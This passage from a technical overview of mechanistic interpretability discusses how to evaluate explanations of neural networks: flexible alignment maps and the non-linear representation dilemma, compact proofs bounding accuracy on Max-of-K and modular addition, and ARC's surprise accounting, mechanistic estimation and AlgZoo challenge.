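A rotation can find only variables that lie along straight directions in the activations. There is growing evidence that networks store some information in other ways, which is a reason to allow more flexible alignment maps. But Sutter and colleagues prove that if there is no limit on how flexible the maps can be, any algorithm that solves a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves it, given fairly mild assumptions.

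The main assumptions are that, at each layer, every input produces a different activation pattern and, for any given answer, some pattern would produce it. The first means that the activations keep all the information about the input. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore work out the input from the activations, compute whatever variable the algorithm needs, and choose a pattern that makes the network give the predicted answer. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

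In the modulo-113 network, for instance, a lookup table and the rotation algorithm could both reach 100 per cent accuracy under maps of this kind, so we could not tell from the score which one the network uses.

The proof covers only networks that solve the task, but Sutter and colleagues also tested networks that don't. They used the IOI task with Pythia language models of four sizes, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the repeated name is the first or second one mentioned. Only the two larger models learned the task, but with a flexible map, the algorithm aligned perfectly with untrained, randomly initialized models of all four sizes.

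They also followed the largest model through training. It began to get the task right at around step 3,000, but the most flexible map scored close to 100 per cent from the start. A rotation's score rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy and approached 100 per cent only near the end.

The results were less extreme on a simpler task, where a small network had to decide whether two pairs of items were alike in the same way (both pairs equal, or both unequal). The most flexible map scored over 80 per cent on an untrained network. But for an algorithm that copies the first item and then computes the answer in a single step, every type of map scored around 50 per cent, no better than guessing. Sutter and colleagues think their maps were too small to find this alignment. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the perfect map it proves to exist can be learned.

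With rotations, the variables for two of the algorithms were much harder to find in the network's third layer than in earlier ones, which suggested where the network computed them. This pattern disappeared with flexible maps, which gave nearly perfect accuracy at every layer.

Restricting the search to rotations avoids the theorem, but it assumes that the network stores the variable linearly, which is part of what the researcher wants to find out. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They find it intuitive that the rotation's score followed the model's ability on IOI, but they can't give a formal reason to prefer rotations. The rotation sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it may have learned part of the task too.

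*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects the theorem to an older philosophical debate over whether almost any physical system can count as carrying out almost any computation, if its states can be translated in any way. Many philosophers assumed that stricter requirements, such as getting the effects of interventions right, would rule this out. The theorem shows that those requirements aren't enough when the translation is unrestricted.

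Testing the map on unfamiliar inputs is the most promising defence. Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on IOI sentences with one set of names, and its accuracy was low on sentences with different names. The map had apparently learned about particular names rather than finding a general variable for sentence structure. Ordinary held-out sentences had not revealed this because they reused the same names. Another useful check is to run the same search on an untrained copy of the network, where a high score can't reflect anything the network learned.

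These criticisms apply less to the balanced coefficients that Nanda and colleagues measured in the modulo-113 network, because the rotation algorithm requires that balance and nobody trained an alignment map to produce it. A flexible alignment map has thousands of parameters, and training sets them to whatever values make the swaps succeed.

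## Using an explanation to prove a bound on accuracy

The tests described so far depend on the researcher's choice of inputs, replacement values or alignment map, and any of these can make an explanation look better than it is. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed a stricter test, which uses the explanation to prove that a network reaches at least a certain accuracy over all possible inputs. If the explanation captures how the network works, the proof should be compact, meaning that it takes much less computation than running the network on every input.

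### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

A compact proof has two parts. One is a computer program *C* that reads a network's weights and returns a number. The other is a mathematical argument that this number is never higher than the network's true accuracy:

$$C(M) \le \text{accuracy}(M) \quad \text{for every network } M \text{ of the given type.}$$

The researcher uses the explanation to decide which calculations the program can skip. A mistaken explanation can make the bound low but not false, because the inequality holds for any weights.

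Gross and colleagues judge a proof by its tightness (the bound divided by the true accuracy) and its length, approximated by the number of arithmetic operations in the program that computes the bound. A program that always returns zero is very short but proves nothing useful. Running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of the network, but makes the proof extremely long. A good explanation should give a tight bound from a short proof.

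Measuring the length of the proof addresses one weakness of causal scrubbing, which gives a score of 100 per cent to the vague hypothesis that the whole network computes the right answer. That hypothesis doesn't let the program skip any computation, so the proof is as long as a brute-force proof.

A compact proof can also be seen as a severe kind of ablation. It assumes that the unexplained parts of the network take whichever of their possible values would reduce accuracy the most, rather than replacing them with zeros or averages. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that the method can score a mechanistic explanation regardless of how researchers found it.

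### Finding the largest of four numbers

The main experiment uses a transformer even simpler than the one that adds modulo 113. It has one layer, one attention head and no MLP. Its task, called Max-of-K with K = 4, is to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Gross and colleagues trained 151 such networks from different random starting points, and on average the networks were right on 99.92 per cent of all possible inputs.

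The networks give more attention to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its attention by about 3.4. With 20, 18, 5 and 3 as input, the head therefore gives about 92 per cent of its attention to 20. The hardest inputs have several numbers just below the maximum. With one 20 and three 19s, the 20 gets only about 53 per cent.

Two other features of the networks matter for the proofs. The order of the numbers makes almost no difference, and neither does the direct path, which connects the last number to the output without going through the attention head. Setting the position-dependent part of the attention scores to zero left average accuracy essentially unchanged, at 99.93 per cent.

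### What each piece of understanding saves

There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running a network on all of them takes about 140 trillion operations. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies, including brute force, and ran them on all 151 networks. The table gives average results for some of them. The last column estimates how many numbers the program must still check without help from the explanation.

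| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | 140 trillion | 1 billion |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 34 million | 16,000 |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2 million | 8,000 |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 34.9% | 2 million | 8,000 |
| Sub-cubic, with simplified attention | 67.5% | 4 million | 4,000 |

The cubic proof is so called because the computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of possible input values, here 64. The head outputs a weighted average of what it copies, so, roughly speaking, a mixture of two distracting numbers can't hurt the prediction more than the worse of the two would alone. To show that the network gets (30, 7, 12, 5) right, the proof only needs to check simpler inputs such as (30, 7, 7, 5) and (30, 12, 12, 5), which contain only the maximum, the last number and one other. The proof also assumes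 the least favourable order, so it doesn't have to check every order separately. This leaves about 180,000 cases. The program computes the network's main tables once and reuses them, so each case takes little computation.

This proof needs little insight into how the network finds the maximum. The weighted-average argument applies to any one-layer transformer without an MLP, so most of the saving comes from knowing the architecture.

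The sub-cubic proofs use more of the explanation. Attention depends mainly on a number's size, so the program can group all numbers well below the maximum and use the worst case for the whole group. For example, if the maximum is 30 and the required gap is 3, it handles 0 to 27 together. It can't guarantee anything about inputs that contain 28 or 29, so it counts them as wrong, although the network nearly always gets them right. Doing this for every input that contains a number 1 below the maximum lowers the bound by about 6 percentage points, and including inputs with a number 2 below brings the total loss to about 12.

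These proofs also take the worst case for each part of the network separately, which can make the guarantee much weaker than necessary. Suppose one part adds *y* to the right answer's lead and another adds 10 − *y*, where *y* can be anything from 0 to 10. The total is always 10, but the worst case for each part is 0, so the proof would guarantee no lead. The averaging trick moves the predictable variation from one part to the other before taking the worst cases, which in this example recovers the full 10. In the experiments, it doubled the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9 to 70.2 per cent with about the same amount of computation.

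The last proof in the table simplifies the attention scores, which form a 64 × 64 matrix with one score for each possible pair of last number and attended number. A standard decomposition splits this matrix into patterns of decreasing strength. The strongest pattern, which favours larger numbers, is about 620 times as strong as the next. The proof keeps that pattern and bounds the effect of the rest. This halves the count of unexplained numbers but would reduce the computation only in networks with more possible inputs and longer internal lists of numbers than this one.

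Testing every input by brute force quickly becomes impossible as inputs get longer. For inputs of 20 numbers, it would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 10²¹ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof still guaranteed an average accuracy of at least 88.4 per cent in under two minutes. Gross and colleagues estimated the true accuracy at 99.5 per cent from a sample.

### Faithfulness and tightness

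If an explanation matches a network more closely, proofs based on it should give tighter bounds. Gross and colleagues tested this with the proofs that reduce attention to its strongest pattern. They measured the ratio of that pattern's strength to that of the next strongest, since a higher ratio means the simplification leaves out less.

Among proofs of the same type, networks with higher ratios got tighter bounds. The trend was clearest for one simple strategy, where a ratio higher by 100 went with a bound about 2 percentage points closer to the true accuracy. The ratio accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in tightness between networks. This supports the idea, but the evidence comes from one approximation in one kind of network, and faithfulness has a narrower meaning here than in the circuit tests.

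Across all the strategies, the relation reverses, and proofs that use more understanding tend to have looser bounds. Gross and colleagues explain that these proofs are also shorter. Each simplification discards some detail, and the proof has to assume the worst case for whatever it discards. Comparing the tightness of two bounds without also comparing the lengths of their proofs is therefore misleading. The cubic proof's bound of 95.3 per cent is tighter than the sub-cubic proof's 70.2 per cent, but this doesn't mean that the cubic proof reflects a better explanation.

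### Small errors with large worst cases

The main obstacle to shorter proofs is that small errors with no known pattern can add up. Suppose a calculation adds 400 numbers, and the explanation's estimate of each is 0.01 too high or too low. If the directions are random, the errors mostly cancel and the total is typically off by about 0.2. Without information about the directions, a proof must allow for all the errors going the same way, which would put the total off by 4. If the right answer leads by 1, it will almost certainly stay ahead, but the proof can't guarantee that.

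The gap grows when one calculation feeds into another. If the next stage adds 400 such totals, each multiplied by 0.05 or −0.05, the typical error is still about 0.2, but the worst case is 80. After a third stage, the worst case is 1,600.

The attention table, which is the product of several smaller tables of weights, posed a similar problem. Simplifying the product itself worked well. Simplifying each smaller table and assuming the errors combine in the worst possible way gave an error bound orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy guarantee trivial. A better way of bounding the errors raised the guarantee to about 32 per cent. Multiplying out the tables would show how the errors actually combine, but the proof is meant to avoid that computation.

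Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors cancel. If so, better interpretability wouldn't solve the problem, because there would be no such reason to find. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens, an approach covered in "Using an explanation to estimate accuracy without sampling".

### How neurons can add angles

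The networks in those experiments had no MLP. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies the MLP in one-layer transformers closely related to the running example. These transformers add modulo 59 and always give the two input numbers equal attention. Nanda and colleagues had identified the waves that enter and leave the MLP in their own network but did not explain how the neurons turn one set into the other, so checking that step meant running the MLP on every input.

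With equal attention, the network averages the two numbers' waves. Using θ and φ for the two angles again, the average of their cosines is

$$\frac{\cos\theta + \cos\varphi}{2} = \cos\!\Big(\frac{\theta-\varphi}{2}\Big)\cos\!\Big(\frac{\theta+\varphi}{2}\Big).$$

The second factor contains half of the angle the network needs, so the MLP has to double it. Each neuron receives this wave shifted by some phase β and replaces the negative half with zero, an operation called ReLU. Cutting off half of a wave creates new waves, including one at twice the original frequency. The neuron's output weights for the candidate answers *c* follow a wave whose phase is 2β. When neurons with phases all around the circle add their outputs together, the double-frequency part builds up and the rest cancels. With infinitely many evenly spread neurons, the sum would become an integral:

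$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\!\Big[\cos\!\Big(\frac{\theta+\varphi}{2}+\beta\Big)\Big]\cos(w_k c + 2\beta)\,d\beta = \frac{2}{3}\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

The right-hand side is the score that the rotation algorithm needs, apart from the constant. A real network has a limited number of neurons, so it approximates the integral with a sum of rectangles, one per neuron.

The weights fit this account closely. In the main network, each neuron's output phase was almost exactly twice its input phase (R² above 0.99). The phases were spread around the whole circle, though about as unevenly as random points would be.

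Yip and colleagues bound the error without trying every input. The curve's slope never exceeds 2, so the curve stays close to the sampled height near each point where a neuron samples it. Adding up the largest possible deviations gives a bound that holds for every *a*, *b* and *c*, and calculating it takes only one pass through the neurons. They also add an allowance for output phases that aren't exactly double the input phases.

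| Frequency | Actual relative error | Proven bound |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

A bound of 1 or more would be useless, because guessing that the integral is zero gives a relative error of 1. The proven bounds are below 1, but they are 10 to 16 times the actual errors. Yip and colleagues attribute this difference to their incomplete understanding of the numerical integration. The errors partly cancel where the rectangles overlap in one place and leave a gap nearby, and the researchers don't know how to calculate this effect efficiently.

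The bounds in the table also cover only the main step inside the MLP. ReLU(*x*) equals |*x*|/2 + *x*/2, and the table covers only the first term. The second term contributes nothing to the ideal integral, and the program can handle it separately because it is linear. When Yip and colleagues bounded both terms together, the best bound for frequency 12 was larger than the average size of the integral. They also left out some smaller contributions to the logits, and they leave a complete bound on the logits to future work.

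The account held for many, but not all, of the other networks they trained. In 100 of 151, every neuron used the same main frequency for its input and output, and they calculated bounds for those networks. They counted each key frequency of each network as a separate case, and the actual errors were small in 82 per cent of cases. Among these cases, the median bound was 47 per cent of the error from guessing zero.

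The averaging formula above implies that the logits should shrink when (θ − φ)/2 is close to a quarter turn, because its cosine is then close to zero. But a formula without that shrinkage, of the same form as the one Nanda and colleagues fitted, explained 98 per cent of the variance in the logits, while the formula with it explained 86 per cent. Yip and colleagues found the reason inside the MLP, where most neurons also carry a weaker wave at twice their main frequency. This second wave strengthens the right answer where the main wave is weak. For the |*x*|/2 term alone, the formula with the shrinkage explained 99 per cent of the variance. So the formula that best fitted the logits did not describe the network's main mechanism.

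### What a bound can settle

The strongest argument for proof is that nobody can improve the result by choosing convenient test inputs. Circuits that score well on average can still fail on particular prompts, as the IOI and docstring circuits did. The Max-of-K proofs cover every valid input. They also bound accuracy separately on different groups of inputs, so a researcher can recalculate the guarantee if some inputs become more common. However, the proofs assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their results. Gross and colleagues expect existing methods to close this gap but did not close it themselves.

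Anyone can test the network that adds modulo 113 on all 12,769 questions, so we wouldn't learn anything new about its accuracy from a proof. A proof would be useful as a measure of the explanation, but a loose bound is hard to interpret because it depends on the mathematician's skill as well as on the explanation. The averaging trick, for example, doubled the guaranteed accuracy without changing any weights. Yip and colleagues' description of the MLP was accurate to within 5 per cent, but the best bound they could prove was about 50 to 70 per cent.

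Gross and colleagues reply that poor bounds suggest gaps in understanding, and that the difficulties of writing proofs are really difficulties in understanding networks. That seems too strong, because knowing that errors cancel, and even measuring by how much, is a kind of understanding, though a worst-case proof can't use it unless someone finds a reason for the cancellation. A tight bound from a short proof is good evidence that a network has the structure the explanation describes, but a loose bound is much weaker evidence against it.

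Proofs also take a lot of work, because until recently researchers had to write one by hand for each kind of network and task. Besides the work on Max-of-K and modular addition, they have proved bounds for networks that learn group operations (covered in "Ruling out rival explanations of the same behaviour"). *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to generate proofs automatically. A crosscoder is a trained tool that describes the activations in several layers of a network using one shared list of features. The proof follows this description through the network and keeps track of how far it might be from the real activations:

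$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta_l.$$

Here ε*ₗ* is the largest possible error after layer *l*, *K*ₗ is the most that the layer can magnify a difference in its input, and δ*ₗ* is the new error that the layer introduces. If four layers could each triple a difference, an error at the start could grow 81-fold. Much of the new error comes from features that affect the same neuron, because the proof treats only the strongest feature at each neuron as explained.

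The experiments used a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. In ordinary crosscoders, the strongest feature accounted for 30 per cent of the total feature strength at a neuron, on average. Penalising the other features during training raised this to 80 per cent, but also increased the crosscoder's errors in reproducing the activations by about 20 per cent. The bounds for a single MLP layer were informative, but those for the whole model remained vacuous.

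## Using an explanation to estimate accuracy without sampling

A compact proof has to allow for the worst way unexplained errors could combine. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to check whether AI systems are safe, supported research on compact proofs but doubts that proofs will ever work for large networks. It proposes using an explanation to calculate a best guess instead. ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) defines an explanation of a trained network as a mechanistic estimate of its loss. In practice, ARC often estimates accuracy, which is closely related to loss.

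An estimate is mechanistic if someone deduces it from the network's weights and structure. Running the network on a thousand random inputs and counting the correct answers isn't mechanistic, because it relies on the untested inputs resembling the tested ones. A mechanistic estimate can still be poor. For example, if a network chooses between ten answers, guessing 10 per cent accuracy before any analysis is mechanistic, but the guess is probably wrong.

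### Assuming no structure by default

Proving that something has no pattern is often hard. For example, about a tenth of the digits of π appear to be zeros, but nobody has proved that this continues forever. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* recommends treating the digits as random until someone points out a pattern, which gives a best guess that one in ten is a zero.

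The same default helps with errors inside a network. In the earlier example of 400 small errors, a mechanistic estimate treats their directions as unrelated and puts the total error at about 0.2, rather than the worst case of 4. ARC's estimate of this kind for the Max-of-K network was much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were.

But the estimate can be wrong if the explanation misses something. ARC points out that researchers already take this risk when they analyse circuits. If one neuron detects curves and feeds another, they assume no third neuron cancels the signal unless someone finds one. This assumption is usually reasonable, but an estimate that ignored the opposing heads in the IOI circuit would have been too high. ARC hopes to reach reliable conclusions by searching thoroughly for structure, but it has no agreed way to tell when a search has been thorough enough.

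An ARC researcher admitted in 2026 that the group has no clear definition of "mechanistic", and offered an example from number theory. Each whole number up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose we check 100 of these numbers and their scores add up to 10. Sampling then estimates the average score as 10/100, or 0.1. For the mechanistic estimate, we count each unchecked number as zero, since there is no known reason to favour either score, and get 10/2³⁰, which is almost zero. We can still choose which numbers to check at random, as long as we don't assume that the others are similar.

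### Surprise accounting

ARC has two ways to score a mechanistic estimate. The first, surprise accounting, measures how surprising the network's behaviour still is once we have the explanation:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}.$$

Both terms are in bits. An explanation adds one bit each time it relies on a fact that was equally likely to be true or false. If the explanation then gives an observed outcome a probability of *p*, that outcome adds log₂(1/*p*) bits, which is zero when *p* = 1 and one when *p* = 1/2.

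ARC's example is a circuit of logic gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The top and bottom halves each combine the same eight inputs through seven AND and OR gates, with NOT gates on some of the connections. A final gate combines the outputs of the two halves. The circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs, even though its wiring looks random.

| Explanation | Bits used | Bits left unexplained | Total |
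|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The AND and OR gates also mirror each other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, TRUE and FALSE are treated as equally likely, so each output has 1 bit of surprise. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of the four possible pairs of inputs. Saying that the final gate is an OR takes one bit to specify and reduces the surprise of each TRUE output to log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.42 bits.

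The NOT gates take more work. Each of 15 connections in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. In each of the eight pairs nearest the inputs, exactly one connection has a NOT gate, and in each of the other seven, either both have one or neither does. Checking this pattern takes 15 bits. This arrangement makes the two halves slightly more likely to disagree, which raises the chance of a final TRUE from 75 to about 78 per cent. That saves only slightly more than the 15 bits used to check the pattern.

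Finally, wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. Checking the seven pairs takes seven bits. Since "not (A and B)" means the same as "(not A) or (not B)", the bottom half is the negation of the top. One half is always true, so the final OR always outputs TRUE and nothing remains to explain.

The NOT pattern was needed for the full explanation, but it barely changed the total. So a partial explanation's score can be a poor indicator of how close a researcher is to a complete one.

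ARC built the circuit by choosing the top half at random and adding a negated copy, so there should be no further structure to find. For a trained network, ARC compares the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that selected the network, both in bits. For instance, picking the best of 1,024 random networks applies 10 bits of optimisation. ARC counts a network as fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the optimisation. By this standard, a lookup table can fully explain a network that has only memorised, as long as no other explanation has a lower total surprise.

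For the network that adds modulo 113, having no explanation leaves about 87,000 bits unexplained, since each of the 12,769 correct answers had a 1 in 113 chance of being right. Naming five key frequencies out of 56 takes only about 22 bits. But the rotation explanation also needs bits to check that hundreds of neurons follow the right waves closely enough, and to handle the 79 neurons that no single frequency describes well. Those bits would probably make up most of the total.

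### Competing with random sampling

The second way to score an estimate is by its squared error for a given amount of computation. The baseline is random sampling, which has an expected squared error of *p*(1 − *p*)/*N* for a network with true accuracy *p* and *N* random inputs. For a network with 95.3 per cent accuracy and 10,000 samples, the typical error is about 0.2 percentage points. A mechanistic estimate is competitive with sampling if its error is no larger than this and it uses no more computation.

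One estimate could be close by luck, so ARC makes many copies of the network and adds enough noise to each copy's weights to change its accuracy significantly. It then estimates each copy's accuracy and averages the squared errors. Training the network again from different random starting points is a better test but takes more compute.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) turns this comparison into a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. For every type of network *M*, it says, there is a mechanistic estimator *G*, and for every setting θ of the weights there is an explanation π whose length is at most proportional to the number of weights. Given π, and in roughly the time it takes to run the network 1/ε² times, *G* should satisfy

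$$\mathbb{E}_c\big[(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)])^2\big] \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$

The right-hand side is the expected squared error from 1/ε² random samples. The input has two parts, *c* and *x*, and *G* has to estimate the average output over all *x* for a randomly chosen *c*. ARC's first version had no *c*, which left a loophole, because π could just contain the network's average output and *G* could return it. With *c* chosen at random, a short explanation generally can't contain the answer for every *c*.

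ARC argues for the principle with a logic circuit that has 100 input bits. A simple calculation suggests that the circuit outputs 1 on half of its inputs, but the true figure is 49 per cent, a difference too large to be chance. Sampling would detect the difference after about 10,000 runs. ARC thinks it must have a cause that an explanation could include, such as gates that reuse the same inputs. Or perhaps only the first ten bits matter, in which case the estimator can try all 1,024 combinations of those bits. This makes the principle plausible, but ARC has not proved it and can't state it fully formally without a definition of "mechanistic".

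ARC wants such estimates mainly for events too rare to sample. Suppose a system fails only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Finding the failure directly would take around 10¹⁸ samples. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, using about three million samples in total, and multiply the results.

Knowing that an explanation exists is of little practical use if nobody can find it. ARC therefore also proposes a version of the principle in which a second program tracks the training process and builds the explanation alongside the network, in about the same time as training takes.

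### AlgZoo

AlgZoo is a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. ARC released it as a challenge to researchers who hope to understand networks completely. It has spent longest on the recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. A recurrent network reads the numbers one at a time and updates a short list of values, its hidden state, after each:

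$$h_{t+1} = \text{ReLU}(W^{hh}h_t + W^{hi}x_t).$$

A last weight matrix turns the final state into one logit per position. ARC tested the networks on numbers drawn from a normal distribution and built improved versions by hand.

| Parameters | Hidden neurons | Numbers to read | Accuracy | Accuracy of hand-built version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 99.99% | 100% |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
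| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | 99% (with 22 neurons) |

**10 parameters.** The second-largest of two numbers is the smaller one. The hand-built network finds it with two neurons. After reading both numbers, one neuron holds *x*₁ − *x*₀ and the other holds *x*₀ − *x*₁, each replaced by zero if negative. The output weights combine them into a logit of *x*₁ − *x*₀ for the first position and *x*₀ − *x*₁ for the second, so the position of the smaller number always gets the larger logit.

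The trained network does nearly the same thing. Its ReLUs divide the possible pairs of numbers into six regions, and within each region the difference between the two logits is *a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁ for some positive *a*₀ and *a*₁. In four regions, knowing which coefficient is larger is enough to show that the network is right. In the other two, the coefficients have to be equal for the network to always be right, and they match to within about 1 part in 2¹¹. The network therefore goes wrong only in two thin wedges where *x*₀ and *x*₁ are almost equal, which cover about 1 in 2π × 2¹¹, or 1 in 13,000, of all cases. The measured error rate is very close to this estimate.

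ARC counts the surprise as follows:

- 14 bits for the signs of all ten weights and for whether each of the four weights in *W*ʰʰ is larger or smaller than 1 in size;
- 4 bits for which coefficient is larger in each of four regions;
- 22 bits for the two near-equalities, at 11 bits each.

The total is 40 bits, with almost nothing left unexplained. Making the coefficients so nearly equal probably required optimisation during training, so ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimisation and is fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding. The estimate also took only a handful of operations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

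For the **32-parameter** network, checking every region separately already takes too much computation, so ARC used approximate symmetries to handle similar regions together. Its two estimates exploit different symmetries and need different amounts of computation. They roughly match the efficiency of sampling. ARC says it "more-or-less" fully understands this network, but is less sure of this than for the smaller one.

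**432 parameters.** The number of regions grows exponentially as a network reads more numbers, and checking them all would cost far more bits than the weights contain. ARC looked instead for neurons with a recognisable job, and found five:

- Neuron 2 holds the largest number so far, leaving out the latest one.
- Neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number raised that maximum.
- Neuron 7 holds the largest number so far minus the latest one.
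- Neurons 6 and 1 hold the same thing as neuron 7, except that neuron 6 leaves out the second-latest number when it finds the largest, and neuron 1 leaves out the third-latest.

These descriptions are approximate, and any maximum below zero counts as zero. If the network has read 0.5, 2.0, 1.0 and 1.5, neuron 7 holds 2.0 − 1.5 = 0.5. Neuron 1 leaves out the 2.0, so it holds 1.5 − 1.5 = 0. The two values differ, which shows that the omitted number was the largest and that the largest of the rest, 1.5, is the second-largest. ARC's hand-built version computes such a leave-one-out maximum for each of the ten positions.

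Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections, and ARC couldn't match them to neurons in the hand-built network. It also hasn't explained how the approximation errors build up. Most importantly, it couldn't use its findings to adequately estimate the network's 95.3 per cent accuracy, so the explanation is incomplete by ARC's own standard. ARC has challenged other researchers to design a mechanistic method that matches sampling on this network, and says that doing so for most of the larger AlgZoo networks would be a major breakthrough.

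### Readers' attempts

Several readers attempted the challenge in comments on the post. One found that the signals reaching four of the neurons from the previous hidden state closely follow a simple formula. The formula combines the largest number so far with the second-largest, using coefficients that depend on how long ago the largest appeared. It explained 99.2 per cent of the variance, though closer to 95 per cent for some subsets of inputs. The reader acknowledged that this was far from a full explanation, since it covered only part of the network and only partly showed how the weights produce the pattern.

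Martin Keane found that setting every input except the two largest to zero raised the accuracy to 100 per cent, which suggests that the network's mistakes come from interference by the other eight numbers. Ablating almost any neuron hurt accuracy badly, so the network seems to use all 16. He also described the hidden state as moving along a spiral as the network processes the input, with the angle indicating the position of the second-largest number.

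Keane received an encouraging reply with a request to turn his argument into an estimate of the network's accuracy, deducing the correlations from the weights rather than only observing them. He then worked out which ReLUs are active at each step, which makes the rest of the calculation linear and easier to analyse. This is closer to deduction, but it describes the network's behaviour without predicting how often the network is right.

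Nobody appears to have met the challenge by early October 2026. When ARC announced a related contest in May, it still described estimation for trained networks as challenging "even for tiny models".

### Networks with random weights

ARC has had more success with untrained networks, where the assumption of no structure is correct by construction. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte et al., 2026) studies MLPs with random weights and inputs. Its algorithm takes such a network's weights and estimates the average output without running any inputs through the network.

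The method, cumulant propagation, starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates a summary of each layer's activations from the previous layer's summary. The summary contains the averages, the covariances (which measure how pairs of neurons vary together) and, in more detailed versions, higher-order statistics that measure departures from a bell curve. When the summary includes statistics up to order *K*, the squared error in a network of width *n* falls in proportion to 1/*n*ᴷ once *n* is large.

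For networks 256 neurons wide with two hidden layers, the best versions had a squared error about 1,000 times lower than sampling with the same computation. With four hidden layers, their squared error was 10 to 100 times lower. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The method was particularly good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. With the computation needed for about 5,700 samples, its relative error stayed below 30 per cent for events with a probability of around 1 in 570,000, which that many samples would almost certainly have missed.

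Depth remains a problem for cumulant propagation. ARC's contest, announced in May and run with the competition platform AIcrowd, asks for better estimates on random networks. The first phase used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. The second phase, open until 17 October 2026, uses wider and shallower networks to give cumulant propagation a better chance. One contestant, jamesrahenry, reports in *predicting a network without running* that the two approaches performed almost equally well at the first phase's dimensions.

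These results don't yet help with the 432-parameter network. Wu and colleagues list trained networks as an open problem and suggest separating the weights into a structured part that training selected and a random remainder. ARC also expects recurrent networks, even random ones, to be much harder than random MLPs, because they apply the same weights at every step, which allows more complicated patterns to develop.

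### How to count the bits

The total surprise depends on how the explanation is written. In the logic-gate example, ARC counts one bit for each pair of connections it compares but none for the idea of comparing the two halves. If that idea was one of 1,000 patterns worth trying, specifying it would take about 10 more bits and raise the total from 23 to 33. The explanation would still be far better than the others in the table, so how it is written matters little when the totals are far apart.

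The test for full understanding is more sensitive, because it compares two numbers that should be nearly equal. ARC didn't measure the bits of optimisation for the 10-parameter network. The only firm limit it gives is the number of bits in the weights, which would be 320 if each weight is a standard 32-bit number. Its conclusion that 40 bits is about right therefore rests on judgement.

A possible remedy is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a fixed number of bits, which is negligible for a large network but could easily exceed 40 bits. The ARC researcher says the group's best current guess is that explanations should be some kind of compression, but he calls many of these ideas half-baked. He adds that ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem that requires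 finding structure and passing it to an estimator.

Squared error mostly avoids the question of encoding because it requires only an estimate, the true value and a count of operations. It is the measure ARC now uses most.

### Explanations that nobody can read

Neither measure requires a person to understand the explanation. ARC expects that explanations of large networks may be as big and incomprehensible as the networks themselves, and it wants algorithms to read them. *AlgZoo* describes ARC's approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but "perhaps not" interpretability.

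ARC's main purpose may not require explanations that people can follow. An algorithm that reliably estimated how often a system would do something catastrophic would be useful even if nobody understood its reasoning. But the quality of such estimates would be a strange measure of human understanding. ARC's work on the 432-parameter network showed what five neurons do and how to build a more accurate network, yet it counts as incomplete because it doesn't yield a good estimate. An unreadable explanation that reliably predicted the network's 95.3 per cent accuracy with little compute would meet ARC's challenge, even if people still had no idea how the network finds the second-largest number.

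## Ruling out rival explanations of the same behaviour

Two rival explanations can do equally well on every test described so far. Modular addition is a clear example, because small transformers can do it in more than one way.

### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention, like the running example. Others had constant attention, so every head always gave both numbers the same weight. Both types learned the task perfectly, and both usually had the numbers arranged around circles in the embedding, but they used the circles differently.

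Zhong and colleagues call the rotation algorithm the Clock. It must multiply a wave in *a* by a wave in *b*, which attention can do because the weight on one number can vary with the other. Constant attention can only add the two embeddings. The networks with constant attention learned a method called the Pizza, which starts from the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle.
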